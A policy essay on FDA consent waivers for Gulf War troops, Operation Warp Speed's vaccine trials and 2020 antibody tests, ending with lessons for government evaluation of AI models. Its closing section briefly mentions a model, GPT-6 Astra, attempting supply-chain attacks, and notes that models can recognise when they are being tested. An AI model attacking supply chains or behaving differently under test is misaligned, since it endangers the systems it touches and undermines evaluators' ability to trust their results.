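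The Army had planned to resume training flights near the airport in December. It postponed them after lawmakers and the NTSB objected, and now hopes to start in January, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. The head of the FAA told a House hearing that his agency had not yet received a formal request and would review safety when it did.

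## Military drug waivers and the Covid-19 vaccine trials

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies can sell in the United States, has helped the government move faster in two emergencies. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it let the Pentagon give troops unapproved products without their consent. In 2020, it oversaw Covid-19 vaccine trials that finished in months without dropping the most important tests.

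### The 1990 consent rule

Anyone who gives people an investigational product, meaning one the FDA hasn't approved for that use, must normally tell them it is investigational and get their consent. Until 1990, the FDA's only exception was for individual patients in life-threatening emergencies who couldn't consent.

In October 1990, as American forces gathered near Iraq, the Pentagon asked for a wider exception to informed consent because it feared chemical and biological attacks. The FDA's *Informed Consent for Human Drugs and Biologics* (1990) reproduces the Pentagon's argument that a soldier who refused protection against nerve gas could endanger the rest of the unit, and that a commander could not excuse that soldier from the mission or defensibly send him into danger unprotected.

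The FDA agreed. On 21 December it issued a rule, effective immediately, and invited comments afterwards. Its commissioner could now waive consent for one product at a time, if there was no satisfactory alternative and withholding the product would be against the troops' interests. An ethics board had to approve each use. The Pentagon had to collect data for the FDA to review, and each waiver would expire after a year or when the operation ended.

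The rule waived the requirement for consent rather than a test. But consent matters most when testing is incomplete, because it lets people decide whether to accept the uncertainty. The FDA was also an outside check, since it neither made the products nor wanted to use them.

The Pentagon obtained waivers for two products:

- **Pyridostigmine bromide** tablets were supposed to make the antidotes for soman, a nerve agent, work better. Doctors had prescribed the drug since 1955 for a muscle disease, at up to 1,500 milligrams a day for years. Soldiers would take 90 milligrams a day for at most a week. Nobody could ethically expose people to soman, so the evidence that the tablets worked came from monkeys.
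- **Botulinum toxoid** was a vaccine against the toxin that causes botulism. Laboratory workers had received it for about two decades, but too few people catch botulism for an ordinary trial.

Randolph Wykoff, an FDA official, told Congress in 1998 that a group of senior FDA staff and an official from the National Institutes of Health had examined each request. They made the Pentagon repeatedly revise the information it planned to give the troops.

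The ethics review was weaker. A military board recommended giving the vaccine only with consent, and then a different military board approved giving it without consent. According to the FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999), the agency learned of the first board's view only after the war, and it is unclear whether the second board knew of it.

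### Broken conditions and missing records

The FDA had approved both waivers by 8 January 1991, just over a week before the air war began. *Pentagon Projects More Judicious Use of Nerve Agent Drug* (Gillert, 1999) reports that an estimated 250,000 American troops received pyridostigmine. About 8,000 received the botulinum vaccine.

The FDA had waived consent for pyridostigmine largely because the Pentagon promised to tell all the troops about the drug's risks and benefits. The Pentagon later said it hadn't had time to distribute the information leaflets. In its own survey, 47% of respondents said they had received inadequate information, according to the FDA's *Letter from Department of Health and Human Services to Edward D. Martin* (1997). Some soldiers took the wrong dose or ignored the order to take the tablets.

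The Pentagon also did little to find out whether the drug had made anyone ill. After the war, the Army sent questionnaires to 42 hospital units that had served in the Gulf, and only 23 replied. The Army asked how many people each unit was medically responsible for, but most of the units that replied counted only their own medical staff.

The vaccine records were worse. The Pentagon had promised to enter each dose in the recipient's permanent immunisation record, but it didn't, because the names of the units that received the vaccine were classified. The doses it reported giving and returning did not add up to the number it had shipped.

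Commanders in the Gulf had also decided to let troops refuse the vaccine, apparently without telling the Pentagon until the fighting stopped. The FDA concluded that the waiver's conditions no longer applied once the vaccine was voluntary, so the military should have obtained written consent, but nobody could produce the signed forms.

The FDA suggested that the problem arose partly because the officials who made promises to it didn't control the commanders who had to keep them. It had no inspectors in the desert, and it didn't send its formal list of violations until more than six years after the war. Even sensible conditions on a waiver do little good if the regulator can't see whether anyone is following them.

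The waiver doesn't explain all of this. When the Army later offered troops in Bosnia an investigational vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, it was supposed to get their consent, but GAO found no record of the vaccine in the permanent files of 141 of 588 recipients.

Without the waiver, most soldiers who expected a nerve gas attack would probably have taken the tablets anyway, but more of them would have known what they were taking and which side effects to report.

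The Pentagon's fear was reasonable, because Iraq had used nerve agents against Iran and the Kurds. But the Pentagon never confirmed that Iraq had soman, and the tablets don't help against sarin, the nerve agent later found in Iraqi stocks.

### The dispute over Gulf War illness

Many veterans came home with lasting fatigue, pain and memory problems, now called Gulf War illness. In its 2008 report, *Gulf War Illness and the Health of Gulf War Veterans*, the Research Advisory Committee on Gulf War Veterans' Illnesses estimated that the illness affected at least a quarter of the 697,000 Americans who served. The committee, a congressionally mandated panel of scientists and veterans, concluded that pyridostigmine and pesticides were "causally associated" with the illness. Studies had repeatedly linked it to both, and veterans with greater exposure tended to report more illness. The committee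 also relied on animal experiments.

Two years later, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health research, rejected that conclusion. It found that neither the human nor the animal evidence was strong enough to show that any particular drug or chemical had caused the illness, according to the Central Advisory Committee on Pensions and Compensation's *Note on the Publication of the United States Institute of Medicine report*. This British government paper also noted that the 2008 report wasn't a systematic review of all the research. That criticism is fair, although Britain's defence ministry had an interest in the outcome because it had long denied that the drug was to blame.

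A basic weakness of the human studies, as the Institute of Medicine's *Gulf War and Health* (2010) points out, is that they linked veterans' self-reported illnesses to self-reported exposures. Someone who has been ill for years may search their memory harder for a cause, or remember taking more tablets than they did.

Even the number of people who took the drug is uncertain. In one national survey, 49% of Gulf War veterans said they had taken it. That would be about 340,000 people, far more than the Pentagon's estimate.

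The effects of pyridostigmine are also hard to separate from those of other exposures. Troops who used pesticides most often took an average of 15 to 19 tablets of the drug in a month, while those who used none took about six. Around 100,000 troops may also have breathed low levels of nerve agent after American engineers blew up an Iraqi weapons depot in March 1991. Pyridostigmine, nerve agents and many of the pesticides all block the same enzyme, so they could produce similar symptoms.

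The National Academies' *Gulf War and Health* (2016) concluded that researchers were unlikely to identify a single definitive cause so long after the war. By then, the federal government had spent more than $500 million on research into the veterans' health. Later studies have the same problem. *Cognitive decrements in 1991 Gulf War veterans*, for example, still had to rely on veterans' memories of how many days they had taken the tablets. *Toxicant Exposures and Health Symptoms in Military Pesticide Applicators* (2024) calls the long-term effect of these chemicals unclear.

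The Institute of Medicine seems right that nobody has proved the drug caused the illness, but that doesn't show the drug was safe for everyone who took it. Good records of who took the tablets would have let researchers compare people who certainly took them with people who certainly didn't. Those records wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because nobody recorded individual exposure to pesticides or nerve agents either.

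### The president's waiver

When the FDA asked in 1997 whether it should keep the 1990 rule, 119 of the 134 comments it received were in favour of revoking it. Congress partly settled the dispute in October 1998 by allowing only the president to grant these waivers. The president had to find in writing that getting consent wasn't feasible, was against the recipient's interests, or was "not in the interests of national security". The defence secretary then had to notify the congressional defence committees.

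The FDA replaced its rule with stricter criteria the following year. At least three members of the ethics board must now come from outside the federal government. The defence secretary must certify that the military can track each product from the supplier to the individual soldier, and must give every recipient an information sheet. The Pentagon must also publish a notice of each waiver as soon as secrecy allows.

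These criteria applied only to the first two grounds. The law set none for a waiver based on national security, which left a president considerable freedom. Still, a written decision by the president is much harder to obtain than a waiver from the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board.

The FDA also tried to make waivers less necessary. In 1999 it proposed accepting animal studies as evidence that a product works if testing it on people would be unethical. It later adopted that approach and used it in 2003 to approve pyridostigmine for use against soman, so the military no longer needed a waiver for the drug.

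### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

In May 2020 the Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed, in which the health and defence departments worked with several drug companies to produce Covid-19 vaccines quickly. The government was the main customer and badly wanted the vaccines to succeed, much as the Pentagon wants new AI models.

A company normally waits for good trial results before it pays for large-scale production, but Operation Warp Speed paid for production while the trials were still running. Moderna received roughly $2.5 billion for development and its first 100 million doses. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech developed their vaccine without the programme's money, but the government promised them $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA allowed its use. If a vaccine had failed, its makers would have thrown the doses away.

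The programme therefore risked money. Nobody outside the trials received a dose before the results were in, whereas an AI model tested in parallel with its use is already in use before its test results are in.

| Step | Usual practice | Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Early and late trials | One after another, often with long gaps | Shortened: phases overlapped or followed at once |
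| Large-scale production | After good results | Moved earlier, during the trials |
| Large randomised trial | Required | Kept |
| Safety follow-up before a decision | Usually at least six months | Shortened to a median of two months |
| FDA review of the data | Often most of a year | Shortened to about three weeks |
| Public meeting of outside advisers | Common for new vaccines | Kept |

Pfizer and Moderna both began their large trials on 27 July 2020. Pfizer enrolled about 44,000 people and Moderna about 30,000. In each trial, half the volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo, and neither they nor the staff assessing them knew which. The researchers then counted how many people in each group developed Covid-19 symptoms and tested positive.

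In Pfizer's trial, 162 people fell ill in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8 ÷ 162). The FDA had announced in June that it would expect a vaccine to prevent at least 50%, so the company couldn't choose a convenient target after seeing its results.

In October the FDA added a requirement that vaccine makers follow at least half the volunteers in a trial for two months after their last dose. Serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. The requirement made a decision before the November presidential election very unlikely, and the White House held up the guidance containing it. The FDA then put the requirement in briefing papers for its outside advisers, after which the White House allowed the guidance to go ahead.

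Safety concerns could also stop a trial. AstraZeneca paused its trials in September after a volunteer fell ill, and the American trial didn't restart for more than six weeks, even though the government had already ordered 300 million doses.

The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. It authorised Moderna's a week later. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the previous record, took about four years in the 1960s.

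The programme was only partly responsible for this speed. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years, and the virus was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough cases to compare. But if the companies had waited for results before starting production, the first large deliveries would probably have come months later, at a time when Covid-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day.

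The shorter process also failed to detect a rare heart inflammation, mainly in young men, which doctors recognised only after millions of people had been vaccinated. Longer follow-up of the volunteers in Pfizer's trial would probably have missed it too, because the trial was too small. About 22,000 of them received the vaccine, so a side effect that struck one person in 100,000 had roughly an 80% chance of affecting none of them. Health officials found the inflammation because they kept monitoring people after authorisation and had records of who had received which vaccine.

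### Antibody tests without prior review

The FDA was less careful with antibody tests, which detect signs of past infection. On 16 March 2020 it let companies sell them without prior review, provided they checked the tests' accuracy themselves, notified the agency and said on the label that it hadn't reviewed them. This policy replaced an outside check with the seller's own, though it wasn't an exemption for government work, because it covered sales to all buyers.

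More than 100 antibody tests were on the market within weeks. University of California researchers tried a dozen of them on stored blood, including samples taken before the pandemic, which couldn't contain antibodies to the new virus. The tests' false positive rates on those samples ranged from zero to about 16%.

When few people have had Covid-19, most positive results from a test with a 16% false positive rate can be wrong. Suppose 50 people in a town of 1,000 have had the disease, and the test correctly identifies 45 of them. It would also give a positive result to 152 of the 950 who haven't had it. More than three-quarters of the positive results would be wrong, and some people who got them might take risks because they thought they were immune.

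On 4 May the FDA reversed its policy and required companies to apply for authorisation within ten business days and meet minimum standards of accuracy. The agency said that some sellers had made false claims about their tests and that some tests had performed poorly. Prior review would probably have kept many of the worst tests off the market, though it would also have delayed some good ones.

### What carries over to AI

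The FDA could correct this mistake in seven weeks because outsiders could buy the tests and try them on blood samples whose correct results were already known. The vaccine trials also had a clear endpoint, since everyone had agreed in advance what counted as a case and how many cases a vaccine had to prevent.

Many AI tests have no such endpoint. For instance, no official standard specifies how often a model would have to attempt supply-chain attacks like GPT-6 Astra's before an agency should refuse to use it. Models can also recognise a test. In addition, an agency may modify a model after testers have finished, whereas every dose of a vaccine follows the same formula.

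An agency can still prepare early, as Warp Speed did. It could sign a conditional contract, build secure servers and train staff while testers examine a model, then write off the cost if the model fails. The agency and the testers would need to agree beforehand on what counts as failure, even if the first threshold is partly a guess. Once the model is in use, the agency should also record which staff use which version and for what, so that investigators don't have to rely on memory if something goes wrong.
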